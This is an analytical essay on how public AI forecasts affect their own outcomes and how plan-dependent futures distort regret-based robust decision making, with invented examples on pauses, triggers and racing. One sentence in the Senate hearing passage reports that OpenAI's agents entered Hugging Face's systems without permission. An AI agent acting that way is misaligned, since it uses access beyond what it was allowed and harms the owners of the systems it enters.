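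### When can a public forecast be right?

A forecaster who knows that people will react to a forecast can adjust it to allow for that. But people will then react to the adjusted forecast, which makes it wrong again, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani recalled in *Reflexive Prediction* that this regress had persuaded some people that nobody could make a correct public prediction about society. They had already answered that argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954). Herbert Simon reached a similar answer that same year for election polls, which can change how people vote.

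*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) relates a published forecast to its outcome with the equation p = R(P), where P is the number published, p is what then happens, and R is the reaction that leads from P to p. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, in which case P is a fixed point of R. At least one fixed point exists if R is continuous (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits).

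The proof is short when the forecast is a single date. Suppose that arrival is always between 0 and 50 years away, whatever the forecaster announces. A forecast of 0 cannot be later than the actual date, and a forecast of 50 cannot be earlier. So as the forecast moves from 0 to 50, the actual date minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If that difference never jumps, it must equal zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.

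The limits on possible arrival dates matter too. If announcing any date made the capability arrive one year after that date, the reaction would be continuous, but no forecast would be right.

### Three invented reactions

Times in the following examples are in years from now. The examples assume that people react to each forecast within days, so the time between forecasts makes no difference.

In the investment example, a nearer forecast attracts money and brings arrival closer. The actual arrival time is 3 years plus half the forecast. If a forecaster announces 10 years, arrival becomes 8 years away. Announcing 8 makes it 7, and announcing 7 makes it 6.5. Each correction halves the remaining error, and the forecasts settle at 6 years.

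In the alarm example, a near forecast frightens governments into slowing AI down, and a distant one makes them complacent. The actual arrival time in years is 12 − 1.5 × the forecast. The correct forecast is 4.8 years, because 12 − 1.5 × 4.8 = 4.8. But a forecaster who starts at 5 years and keeps replacing the forecast with the arrival time it would produce moves further from 4.8 each time.

| Announcement | Investment example | Alarm example |
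|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 5.81 |
| 6 | 6.13 | 3.28 |
| Correct forecast | 6 | 4.8 |

A forecaster who knew the formula could announce 4.8 at once and be right. Without it, a forecaster could still approach 4.8 by moving only halfway towards each new result, which gives 5, then 4.75, then about 4.81. The swings in the alarm example therefore come partly from how large the forecaster's corrections are, as well as from how strongly governments react.

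In the clampdown example, the government clamps down only if the forecast is under 3 years. Arrival takes 6 years with a clampdown and 2 years without one. A forecast of 2 years is therefore wrong because it triggers the clampdown, and a forecast of 6 is wrong because it doesn't. No other single date can be right either, because the arrival time drops from 6 years to 2 when the forecast reaches 3, skipping the point where the two would otherwise have matched.

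A gradual policy would make a correct forecast possible again. Suppose the government imposes full restrictions at a forecast of 2 years, none at 4, and proportionate ones in between, so that the time to arrival falls steadily from 6 years to 2 as the forecast rises from 2 years to 4. A forecast of 3⅓ years is then correct. But the policy still reacts steeply, so a forecaster who tried to reach 3⅓ by revising each forecast all the way to the arrival time it produced would overshoot.

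Whether real reactions are smooth depends on who is reacting. In an election, millions of voters each make a small difference, so a slightly different poll will usually change the result only slightly. Palacio-Vera's model likewise assumes that no individual has a noticeable effect on the total. Frontier AI depends on a few companies and governments, and some of their decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to pass a licensing law. Jumps are more likely here than in the settings Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind.

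Even when a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing the full reaction to it, including how far people will believe it. Palacio-Vera finds that the forecaster can know less when enough people are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. When nearly everyone is a "tracker", who does what they expect others to do, belief in the forecast can create the outcome, as in a bank run. Someone forecasting AI has to allow for both, because investors who buy when they expect others to buy are trackers, while a regulator who steps in only when companies seem unlikely to restrain themselves acts more like a hermit.

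### Stable predictions and best predictions

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction". If a bank predicts that a borrower will default, for example, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the old model's predictions have affected. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about AI systems that make forecasts, applies the same idea to published probabilities.

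A prediction is "performatively stable" if, given how people react to its announcement, no other prediction would be more accurate. In the investment example, a forecast of 6 years is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated corrections lead to a single stable prediction if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most that outcomes can shift when the prediction changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the penalty for errors curves around its lowest point, and β is how fast the penalty's slope can change as the prediction or the outcomes change. For one date and a squared-error penalty, γ equals β, so the condition holds when a one-year change in the forecast moves arrival by less than a year. Arrival moves by half a year in the investment example, which meets the condition, and by a year and a half in the alarm example, which does not.

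A forecaster can sometimes score better by departing from the stable forecast, the one that remains correct after it is published. Suppose announcing a probability p that a model will cross a threshold next year makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.6 × p. The stable forecast is then 50%. If the penalty is the squared error, counting the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, announcing 50% always gives a penalty of 0.25. Announcing 100% makes the event 80% likely, so the average penalty is 0.20.

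Announcing 100% improves the forecaster's score by making the outcome more predictable, even though the event then happens only 80% of the time. Announcing 0% gives the same average penalty, because the event then happens 20% of the time. A forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to prefer either announcement, but the danger to the public is four times as great after an announcement of 100%. Rewarding forecasters for accuracy is usually sensible, but when people react this strongly to a forecast, it can reward exaggeration in either direction.

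### Do probabilities solve the problem?

Careful forecasters give probabilities rather than single dates, but the problem in the clampdown example remains. Suppose the government clamps down whenever the announced chance of arrival within three years exceeds 50%. If the forecast is above 50%, arrival takes six years, so the true chance is zero. If it is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and arrival takes two years, so the true chance is 100%. No announced probability is correct, because the government's response changes abruptly at 50%.

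Probabilities do help if the forecaster cannot tell exactly when the government will act. Suppose the chance of a clampdown rises smoothly and always equals the announced probability. If the forecaster announces 50%, a clampdown follows half the time and the threshold is crossed within three years the other half, so the forecast is right. If the government publishes a precise trigger, it removes this uncertainty, and a correct forecast may no longer exist.

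The difficulty also arises in less stark cases. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to markets under uncertainty. Jordan found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Do AI forecasts have this effect?

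RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that AI forecasts can affect what they predict by changing people's expectations. It says that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem more urgent, whereas pessimistic ones may reduce investment or encourage complacency. These effects can counteract each other. RAND does not measure them for AI, and its main example comes from the chip industry.

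In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he revised in 1975 to every two years. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues recount in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that this trend predicted the industry's progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association adopted it in a formal roadmap. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to that pace.

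The adoption is documented, and Moore was well placed to judge its effect. But chips had been improving quickly for decades before the association's 1994 roadmap, so the roadmap cannot explain the whole trend, and there is no chip industry without a roadmap to compare against. The roadmap also helped companies coordinate. A company planning a new generation of chips needs its suppliers to have the right machines ready on the same date, and suppliers could learn from the roadmap what to prepare. A forecast that some company will build a superhuman AI in 2027 may raise expectations, but it doesn't give suppliers a comparable specification.

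*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, has one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Its authors said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending a course of action, though they hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later.

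The scenario reached people in power. US Vice-President J.D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, addressed a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

Access to politicians does not necessarily change what they do. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing was dominated by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without permission. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. If the hearing leads to a law, the break-in will explain it at least as well as Kokotajlo's forecast.

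The effect on investment is even harder to establish. In recent years forecasters have brought their dates forward while companies have spent more on AI. This could be because forecasts attracted money, or because forecasters reacted to the money or to the progress it bought. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) proposed AI companies' revenue as one basis for their forecasts. The claim that *AI 2027* increased spending is plausible, but it remains a conjecture until someone finds a budget or an investment that changed because of it.

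Forecasts and investment may influence each other, so forecasters risk counting the same evidence twice. RAND rates capital investment as one of the more robust signals about timelines because it shows what the industry believes. But if investors rely partly on published forecasts, a forecaster who treats their spending as independent confirmation may be counting earlier forecasts as new evidence.

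*AI 2027*'s early record shows no sign of a strong self-fulfilling effect. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. That does not rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how fast progress would have been if they had not published the scenario.

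Influence among forecasters is much easier to see. METR's report on faster research at Anthropic prompted several people to revise their forecasts within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Someone who counts each revision as separate evidence would be counting METR's report several times. RAND warns more generally that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and can therefore make the same mistakes.

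In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and do not show that automated researchers could quickly produce AI that surpasses experts in every other field. Tadepalli also thinks more computation for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the pace depends on spending that investors could increase or withdraw, so their expectations have more influence over the date.

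### Forecasts with conditions attached

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, brought its dates forward several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

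METR's report was their largest single reason. METR had estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, and they calculated that AI's own contribution to research accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up within that. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large contribution by November. Their methods, several of which simply extend recent trends, give dates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

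The forecast is also conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post, the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecast and the recommendation are consistent because the forecast describes what they expect if nobody takes their advice. If governments impose a long pause and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the condition will not have been met, so the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

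An overall probability has to include the chance that people slow down. Suppose the chance that dangerous capabilities arrive in 2027 is 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10%, or 52%. A reader who mistakes the 70% for the overall forecast will overestimate the danger, but the 52% alone doesn't show how much a slowdown would help.

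Making the forecast conditional also solves the problem in the clampdown example, where no single date was correct. The forecaster can say that dangerous capabilities will arrive in two years if the government does nothing and in six if it clamps down. Both parts remain true whatever the government decides, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict the decision and can warn of a two-year arrival without being proved wrong when the government acts on the warning.

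The AI Futures Project's condition covers only one kind of reaction. If the forecast of 2027 persuades investors to spend more, the superhuman researcher could arrive earlier even if the condition holds. To guard against that effect, the forecast would also have to specify investment, for example by giving one date for current spending plans and another for twice as much. Forecasters would also need to define in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown, such as whether a three-month pause by one company qualifies. Otherwise, they can excuse a missed date afterwards.

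*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a public forecasting platform where users could ask for the most likely future, or specify an event and ask what would follow. The platform would label the two kinds of answer differently so that nobody mistook an imagined scenario for a prediction. Asking what would follow from an event is more useful for policy, but it has its own pitfall.

A forecast of what will happen if governments pause can describe either the futures in which they turn out to pause or what would happen if they chose to. These differ because governments are more likely to pause when AI is already advancing quickly. In the invented example below, fast and slow progress are equally likely.

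| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of arrival within three years without a pause | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of arrival within three years with a pause | 50% | 5% |

Dangerous capabilities arrive within three years in 41% of the futures with a pause and 34% of the futures without one. A pause therefore appears to make early arrival more likely, even though it lowers the chance whether progress is fast or slow. This happens because progress was already fast in four in five of the futures with a pause.

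A government deciding whether to pause should instead keep the chances of fast and slow progress at 50% each and change only its own decision. The chance of arrival within three years is then 27.5% with a pause and 55% without one, so pausing halves it. A prediction market on what would happen if governments paused could give the 41% and 34% accurately and still lead the government to the wrong decision.

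## What goes wrong when the futures depend on the plan?

The government deciding on a pause could compare its options correctly because it had a probability for every case. Planners who use robust decision making (RDM) usually have no such probabilities, so they often compare plans by regret. Regret requires the future to be the same for every plan, but a planner who labels each future by its arrival date cannot meet this requirement when one of the plans moves the date.

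### A ranking that reverses

In an invented example, a government can afford only one of two plans. Plan A pays for defences such as secure computer networks and vaccine stockpiles. Plan B speeds up AI development at a national laboratory so that researchers can study a dangerous model sooner and learn how to control it. Analysts estimate the loss under each plan if dangerous capabilities arrive early and if they arrive late.

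| Plan | Loss, early arrival | Loss, late arrival | Regret, early | Regret, late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plan B loses less at either date because the researchers have learned more about the hazard. It has no regret in either future, so the government seems to have no reason to consider plan A.

The mistake is in A's regret of 10 for late arrival. The analysts got that figure by subtracting B's loss of 20 from A's loss of 30, as if arrival would still have been late under plan B. But plan B speeds up development. If it always makes arrival early, the government can never end up with B's loss of 20, and the analysts have compared plan A with an outcome that cannot happen.

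They can correct this if they define each future by an underlying state that neither plan changes, in this case how fast AI developers elsewhere are moving. If those developers are moving fast, dangerous capabilities arrive early under both plans. If they are moving slowly, the capabilities arrive late under plan A and early under plan B.

| Plan | Loss, fast field | Loss, slow field | Regret, fast | Regret, slow | Largest regret |
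|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Every loss in the second table comes from the first, but plan A now has the smaller maximum regret.

Let L(i, d) be the loss from plan i when arrival comes at date d. In the first table, the regret of plan i is L(i, d) minus the smallest L(k, d) over all plans k, at the same d. Let D(i, s) be the arrival date under plan i in underlying state s. The correct regret is L(i, D(i, s)) minus the smallest L(k, D(k, s)), which uses each plan's own arrival date. The two formulas give the same answer when no plan affects the date. Similarly, planners on the Thames could use a fixed set of sea-level curves because their plans did not affect sea level.

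The reversal depends on the rule for choosing a plan. A planner who only wants to minimize the worst loss prefers plan B in both tables, because B never loses more than 60 and A can lose 80. RDM analysts often instead count the futures in which a plan's regret stays below some limit. With a limit of 25, both plans pass in every future in the first table, but plan B fails in the second if the field is slow.

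The problem also arises only if plan B has a large effect on the arrival date. Suppose that in a slow field B moves arrival a fraction f of the way from late to early, and that its loss rises in proportion, from 20 at f = 0 to 60 at f = 1. B's loss then exceeds A's by 40f − 10, which is more than A's largest regret of 20 only if f is above three-quarters. A planner with little influence on the date, such as a hospital, can therefore label futures by arrival date without harm.

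### What decision theorists require of a state

The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed ranking options by their largest regret, also developed the best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In that theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a "state" is a feature of the world that the agent cannot control. An "act" assigns an outcome to each state. A government that can choose plan B has some control over the arrival date, so the date is not a state in this sense.

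The encyclopedia gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The natural way to divide up the future is by how long the smoker will live, but smoking affects that. Savage would instead define the states by how the smoker's body tends to react to smoking, which is settled before they decide. In the same way, the government can define its states by the speed of the field instead of the arrival date.

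Ignoring this requirement can make bad arguments look conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He is using "dominance" reasoning, which recommends an option that is better in every state. His mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying makes it more likely. The first table's support for plan B depends on the same mistake.

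Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives a larger example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A country must decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will copy its choice. Disarming scores higher than arming both in war (−50 against −100) and in peace (50 against 0). But someone who believes in deterrence might put the chance of war at 10% if both countries arm and 80% if neither does. Arming then scores −10 on average, and disarming scores −30.

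The four scores aren't enough to decide whether the country should arm, because they don't include how much that decision changes the chance of war. If war were equally likely either way, disarming would be better by 50 points.

Jeffrey's theory permits such dependence. Savage multiplies the value of each outcome by the probability of the state, whereas Jeffrey uses the probability of the state given the act. In the government's case, let q be the chance of early arrival under plan A, and suppose early arrival is certain under plan B. Plan A's expected loss is 30 + 50q and plan B's is 60, so plan A is better if q is below 60%.

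Dependence also affects what analysts can leave out. Under Savage's "sure-thing principle", a planner can ignore any state in which two options have the same outcome. Suppose late arrival means a loss of 20 under either plan, while early arrival still means a loss of 80 under A and 60 under B. A planner who ignores late arrival will choose B. In a slow field, however, A is better, because it leads to late arrival and a loss of 20, while B leads to early arrival and a loss of 60. The loss from late arrival therefore affects the choice even though it is the same under both plans. If it were 70, B would be better in both fields.

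The size of a loss that both plans share can therefore decide between them. Analysts commonly omit such shared items to save work, but the items cancel out only if both plans lead to the same arrival date. If an analysis of AI policy leaves out the ordinary benefits of an extra year without dangerous AI because every plan has them, it will undervalue plans that provide the extra year.

### The cost of avoiding probabilities

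Jeffrey's approach requires a probability for each arrival date under each plan. Planners use RDM because they cannot agree on even one set of probabilities, and they would find it harder to agree on a separate set for every plan.

They can reduce the burden by asking only whether q is below 60%, because the government doesn't need an exact value. If its experts' estimates run from 30% to 50%, plan A is better on all of them. If they run from 40% to 80%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, but it identifies which disagreement matters. RDM analysts already work with ranges of probabilities in this way.

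Conditional probabilities from past records can also mislead, as in the prediction-market example, if governments tend to choose plan B when they already expect an early arrival.

Causal decision theory was a response to that problem. The philosopher David Lewis proposed listing "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how everything the agent cares about depends, or does not depend, causally on the available acts. The planner gives each hypothesis a probability and averages the value of each act over them. "If we choose A, arrival is late; if we choose B, it is early" is a small dependency hypothesis and also the slow field in the government's second table. A planner who refuses to assign probabilities can therefore use Lewis's hypotheses as the states and calculate regret instead of averaging.

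*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) treats the independence of states and acts as advice about how to set up a decision. This advice is standard and also appears in textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. It is hard for someone planning for AI to follow, because although they no longer need probabilities, they do need to list all the ways companies, investors and governments might respond to each plan.

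### Which underlying states belong on the list?

Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, gives a mechanical way to make such a list. The method starts with the possible acts and consequences, and defines a state as any assignment of one consequence to each act. For the government's choice, two plans and two arrival dates give the following four states.

| Underlying state | Arrival under A | Arrival under B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
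|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast field | Early | Early | 20 | 0 |
| Slow field | Late | Early | 0 | 30 |
| Very slow field | Late | Late | 10 | 0 |
| Backlash | Early | Late | 60 | 0 |

In the backlash state, plan A lets companies carry on as before. Plan B leads to a frightening accident at the national laboratory, and governments then clamp down on everyone.

The government's original table is equivalent to using only the fast and very slow fields, where the plan doesn't affect the date. Adding the slow field raises B's largest regret to 30 and makes A the better choice. Adding the backlash raises A's largest regret to 60, which makes B better again.

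Karni allows people to exclude a state when they agree that an act cannot lead to the consequence assigned to it, for example because that would break the laws of physics. Nobody can rule out a political backlash on those grounds. Some planners will find it far-fetched, and others will remember how accidents changed the politics of nuclear power. Leaving the backlash out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, but if it is included, it can affect the largest regret as much as the most plausible state can. A planner who has refused to assign probabilities still has to judge whether to include it, and here that choice decides the result.

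The problem is not limited to regret. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows how a tiny change in the list of states can explain a famous puzzle about bets on coloured balls. People who know that an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue often prefer betting on red to betting on green, but also prefer betting on "green or blue" to betting on "red or blue". No set of probabilities for the three colours makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected winnings. But both can be consistent with it if people suspect that the experimenter has added one extra ball that favours whichever bets they chose. An analyst who assumes that everyone uses the official list of states may call these people irrational when they are using a longer list.

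Karni's method also produces very long lists of states. Five plans and ten possible arrival years give 10⁵, or 100,000. Analysts can shorten the list by ranking the plans from slowest to fastest and assuming that a faster plan never leads to a later arrival. This leaves 2,002 states, which a computer can manage, but it also excludes any backlash in which a faster plan delays arrival.

Each new plan makes the list of states longer. In an ordinary RDM study, analysts redesign a plan that has failed and test the new version against the same futures. When the futures depend on the plan, they also have to decide what would happen under the new version in each state. If dangerous capabilities could arrive in any of ten years, adding a sixth plan splits every state into ten, one for each year they could arrive under that plan.

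Planners also cannot fully check the list afterwards. Karni points out that a patient who has an operation at one hospital never finds out how the same operation would have gone at another. If the government chooses plan B and arrival is early, it cannot tell whether the field was fast or slow, because B leads to early arrival in both cases. Supporters of B can say that the hazard was coming anyway and that the country was lucky to have studied it. In the two-field example, the government would have learned the answer under plan A, because arrival under A is early only if the field is fast.

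### Two ways in which a decision can affect uncertainty

Operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan for factories, airlines and energy companies, call this problem decision-dependent uncertainty. They have studied it since the late 1990s, often with examples from oil and gas. They usually distinguish between decisions that change the probabilities and decisions that change when the planner learns the truth. If an oil company drills badly, it may cause a leak between layers of rock and lose some of the oil. Drilling a test well lets the company find out sooner how much oil there is, without changing the amount.

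A subsidy for AI data centres makes the early arrival of dangerous capabilities more likely, while testing whether an existing model can help someone make a weapon changes only what people know about that model.

Most of this research assumes that the planner has probabilities. In *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty*, Zhang and Feng instead use sets of possible values, which suits planners who are unwilling to say how likely each value is. A decision can change the shape or size of a set. For instance, dangerous capabilities might arrive at any time within ten years under plan A, but within four years under plan B.

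Those two ranges are enough for a planner who wants to limit the worst loss, because each plan's worst case lies within its own range. To calculate regret, the planner also needs to know which dates under the two plans belong to the same underlying state. If arrival would take two years under plan B, for example, the ranges do not show whether it would take two years or ten under plan A.

Zhang and Feng describe a simple transformation that can sometimes supply the missing link. The analyst picks a fraction between 0 and 1 that no decision affects, and multiplies it by each plan's upper limit. A fraction of one half gives five years under plan A and two under plan B. The fraction then serves as an underlying state, assuming that a world that is slow under one plan is also slow under the other.

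Water planners have run into the same limitation. Erfani, Pachos and Harou (2020), in *Endogenous and Exogenous Uncertainty in Adaptive Water Resource Planning*, say that analysts can represent outside uncertainty with a set of scenarios chosen in advance, but not when the choice and timing of projects determine which uncertainties matter and when. The paper demonstrates an alternative method on an invented water system, so it does not show how often switching to it would change a real decision.

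### Some dangers can be measured only by building the model

Adaptive plans depend on evidence arriving while the planner waits. A tide gauge on the Thames records the sea level whether or not anyone builds a wall. But for some AI capabilities, the only conclusive evidence comes from training and testing the model.

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its next model will have a dangerous ability. It can build the model at once or secure its computers first. Analysts also consider having it wait to see whether the model would be dangerous and pay for security only if so.

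| Plan | Loss if the model is dangerous | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 100 | 0 |
| Secure the computers, then build | 30 | 10 |
| Wait for the answer, then secure if needed | 30 | 0 |

Waiting for the answer looks at least as good as the other plans in both columns, but it is impossible if the answer comes only from building the model. An analyst who copies the design of a climate study, where monitoring data arrive on schedule, can easily include this option by mistake. Securing the computers first would then look like a waste of money.

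If a developer builds a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and it is, the dangerous capability has already arrived, as the arrival date is defined. The developer still learns something valuable and may be able to keep the model locked away, but the result comes too late to help it decide whether to finish its precautions before arrival.

Zhang and Feng's example of a pilot plant suggests a partial solution. An investor who does not know how much a large factory will produce can build a small one first. The small factory's output narrows the range of likely outputs for the large one, provided that the two are closely related. Zhang and Feng distinguish between decisions that control whether an uncertain quantity ever exists and decisions that control whether anyone observes it. The pilot plant's output, for example, does not exist until someone builds the plant.

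A smaller AI model can serve as the pilot. Suppose the pilot adds 5 to the developer's losses, and the developer secures its computers only if the pilot shows signs of danger. If the signs are reliable, the developer loses 35 when the full model is dangerous and 5 when it is harmless. The largest regret under this plan is 5, compared with 10 for securing the computers first and 70 for building at once. These regrets are calculated without the option of waiting for the answer, which is impossible.

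But if the dangerous ability appears only in the full model, the developer will see nothing wrong with the pilot and build without precautions. It then loses 105, and its regret rises to 75. Small training runs miss much of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale, so they could plausibly miss some dangerous abilities too. A planner who thinks this possible should secure the computers first, unless the precautions cost far more than in this example.

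The pilot may also change when the dangerous capability arrives. Researchers who study a small model closely may discover how to train the large one more cheaply, so the experiment that reveals the hazard would also bring it nearer. By contrast, a government that tests a model after a company has built it gains information without having caused that model to exist, although the company may have built it partly because it expected the government to become a customer.

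### Searches that blame the wrong cause

RDM analysts call their search for clusters of failures "scenario discovery". Helgeson describes a study of water supply in California that had 16 uncertain inputs, including population growth and the cost of using water efficiently. The researchers took 500 combinations of those inputs, and a computer search found two groups of conditions that accounted for 75% of one plan's failures. Each group used only a few of the inputs, which made it easy for managers to understand.

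Those inputs were all supposed to be independent of the plan. If analysts give the search an arrival date that depends on the plan, the result can be accurate but misleading.

In 100 simulated futures for the government's choice, the field is fast in 40, slow in 40 and very slow in 20. The government counts any loss above 50 as a failure. Plan B leads to early arrival in the fast and slow fields, so it fails 80 times. The search will find that plan B fails exactly when arrival is early, which looks like a perfect explanation. The natural response is to keep plan B and add protection against early arrival.

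But in the 40 slow-field futures, plan B caused the early arrival. Under plan A, arrival would have been late and the government would have lost 30, which does not count as a failure. The search cannot distinguish these cases from the 40 in which arrival was going to be early anyway. Analysts can avoid this by running both plans in each underlying state and searching only among conditions that neither plan affects. They would then find that plan B fails unless the field is very slow, and that plan A succeeds in half of the cases where plan B fails.

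The error can grow when analysts ask how much a failure matters. In the approach Helgeson describes, analysts find the troublesome scenarios before considering how likely they are. Experts can estimate the chance of fast population growth in California without knowing which water plan the state will choose, but the chance of early arrival depends on the plan. If the 100 futures are equally likely, that chance is 40% under plan A and 80% under plan B. Someone who has plan A in mind and answers 40% will make plan B look half as likely to fail as it is.

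### There is no neutral "no policy" case

Planners often begin by asking what will happen if they do nothing. Helgeson gives the example of a study of Boston's water supply that started by calculating how much warmer or drier the climate could become before the existing reservoirs failed to meet demand reliably. This baseline works well because Boston's decision to leave its reservoirs alone does not affect the rain.

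Doing nothing about AI is less clearly defined. A government might stay silent, promise never to regulate, or keep its existing subsidies and export controls. Investors would react differently to each. A firm promise not to regulate could attract money that silence would not, and so make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

Many published forecasts already include a guess about policy, so they do not solve this problem. Suppose dangerous capabilities would arrive in four years without a licensing law and in six with one. A forecaster who thinks the law has an even chance of passing would average these and forecast five years. An analyst who treats that as the "no policy" figure and adds the law's two-year delay will expect arrival in five years without the law and seven with it.

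The analyst gets the delay right but puts both dates a year too late. If the government needs five years to prepare its safeguards, the analysis shows that without the law they would be ready just in time, but they would actually be a year late. The condition attached to the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 avoids part of this problem, but an analyst who uses the forecast still has to ask which subsidies and other policies it assumes.

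Scenario discovery makes the choice of baseline more important. Helgeson notes that analysts usually divide the futures according to where one favoured plan succeeds or fails, and that this division may suit the other plans less well. Repeating the search with each plan as the starting point reduces this bias, but it would not correct a set of futures that was built assuming one of the plans.

### When the response moves the indicator

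Helgeson describes an adaptive plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport. If aircraft emissions rose by more than 10%, the airport would charge polluting planes higher landing fees. If the fees work, airlines will send cleaner planes and emissions will fall below the trigger. The airport then needs a rule for what to do. If it removes the fees because emissions are low, the polluting planes may return.

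Managers at Schiphol can plan for the fees' effect on emissions because they intend it. A plan's effect on the future is more dangerous when it shortens the time left to prepare. Suppose an index of AI capability rises by 10 points a year, and stronger safeguards, which take two years to build, become necessary at 100. The government sets its trigger at 80. When the index reaches 80, the government starts work on the safeguards and also funds a laboratory to build more capable models for study, as in plan B. If that funding raises the index's growth to 15 points a year, the index reaches 100 after 16 months, eight months before the safeguards are ready. To finish them in time, the government would have needed to set the trigger at 70.

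A response that slows AI development can cause a different mistake. Suppose the government restricts large training runs at 80, and growth falls to 5 points a year. The safeguards are ready two years before the index reaches 100. A later government might conclude from the slow growth that the restrictions were unnecessary, and move the trigger to 90 for the next threshold of the same kind. Without the restrictions, the index would again rise by 10 points a year, leaving one year to prepare safeguards that take two.

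## Why can a trigger speed up the race it was meant to slow?

In that example, the restrictions slowed everyone because they applied to every developer and none expected them. Real triggers usually bind only some developers, and people can read them long before they fire. A trigger can therefore provoke a racing response, in which a developer or state speeds up in response to a rival's capability, pause or trigger, or in anticipation of one. Rivals may overtake a developer that has paused, and developers may hurry to act before a rule takes effect. When a trigger fires, rivals also learn how close the leader is to something valuable.

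### What one developer's pause can buy

If a trigger makes only the leading developer pause, its nearest rival may cross the threshold first. A pause of p months therefore delays the capability's arrival by p months or by the rival's lag of d months, whichever is shorter. If the rival trails by three months, a two-month pause delays arrival by two months. A one-year pause delays it by only three, and the rival then has the capability for nine months before the leader does.

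The true delay may be shorter, because a paused developer can store up chips and ideas and so lose less than p months. The limit also depends on the rival keeping its pace. A rival that relies on the leader's published methods may slow down when the leader stops publishing, which lengthens d, but one that sees a chance to take the lead may speed up. If it gains a months, arrival is delayed by the smaller of p and d − a, so arrival comes sooner when a is larger than d. If the lead is one month and investors respond to the pause by giving the rival enough money to finish two months sooner, dangerous capabilities arrive a month earlier than they would have without the pause. Chips take time to buy, so a rival probably can't gain much during a short pause, but a small gain is enough to bring arrival forward when the lead is only a few weeks.

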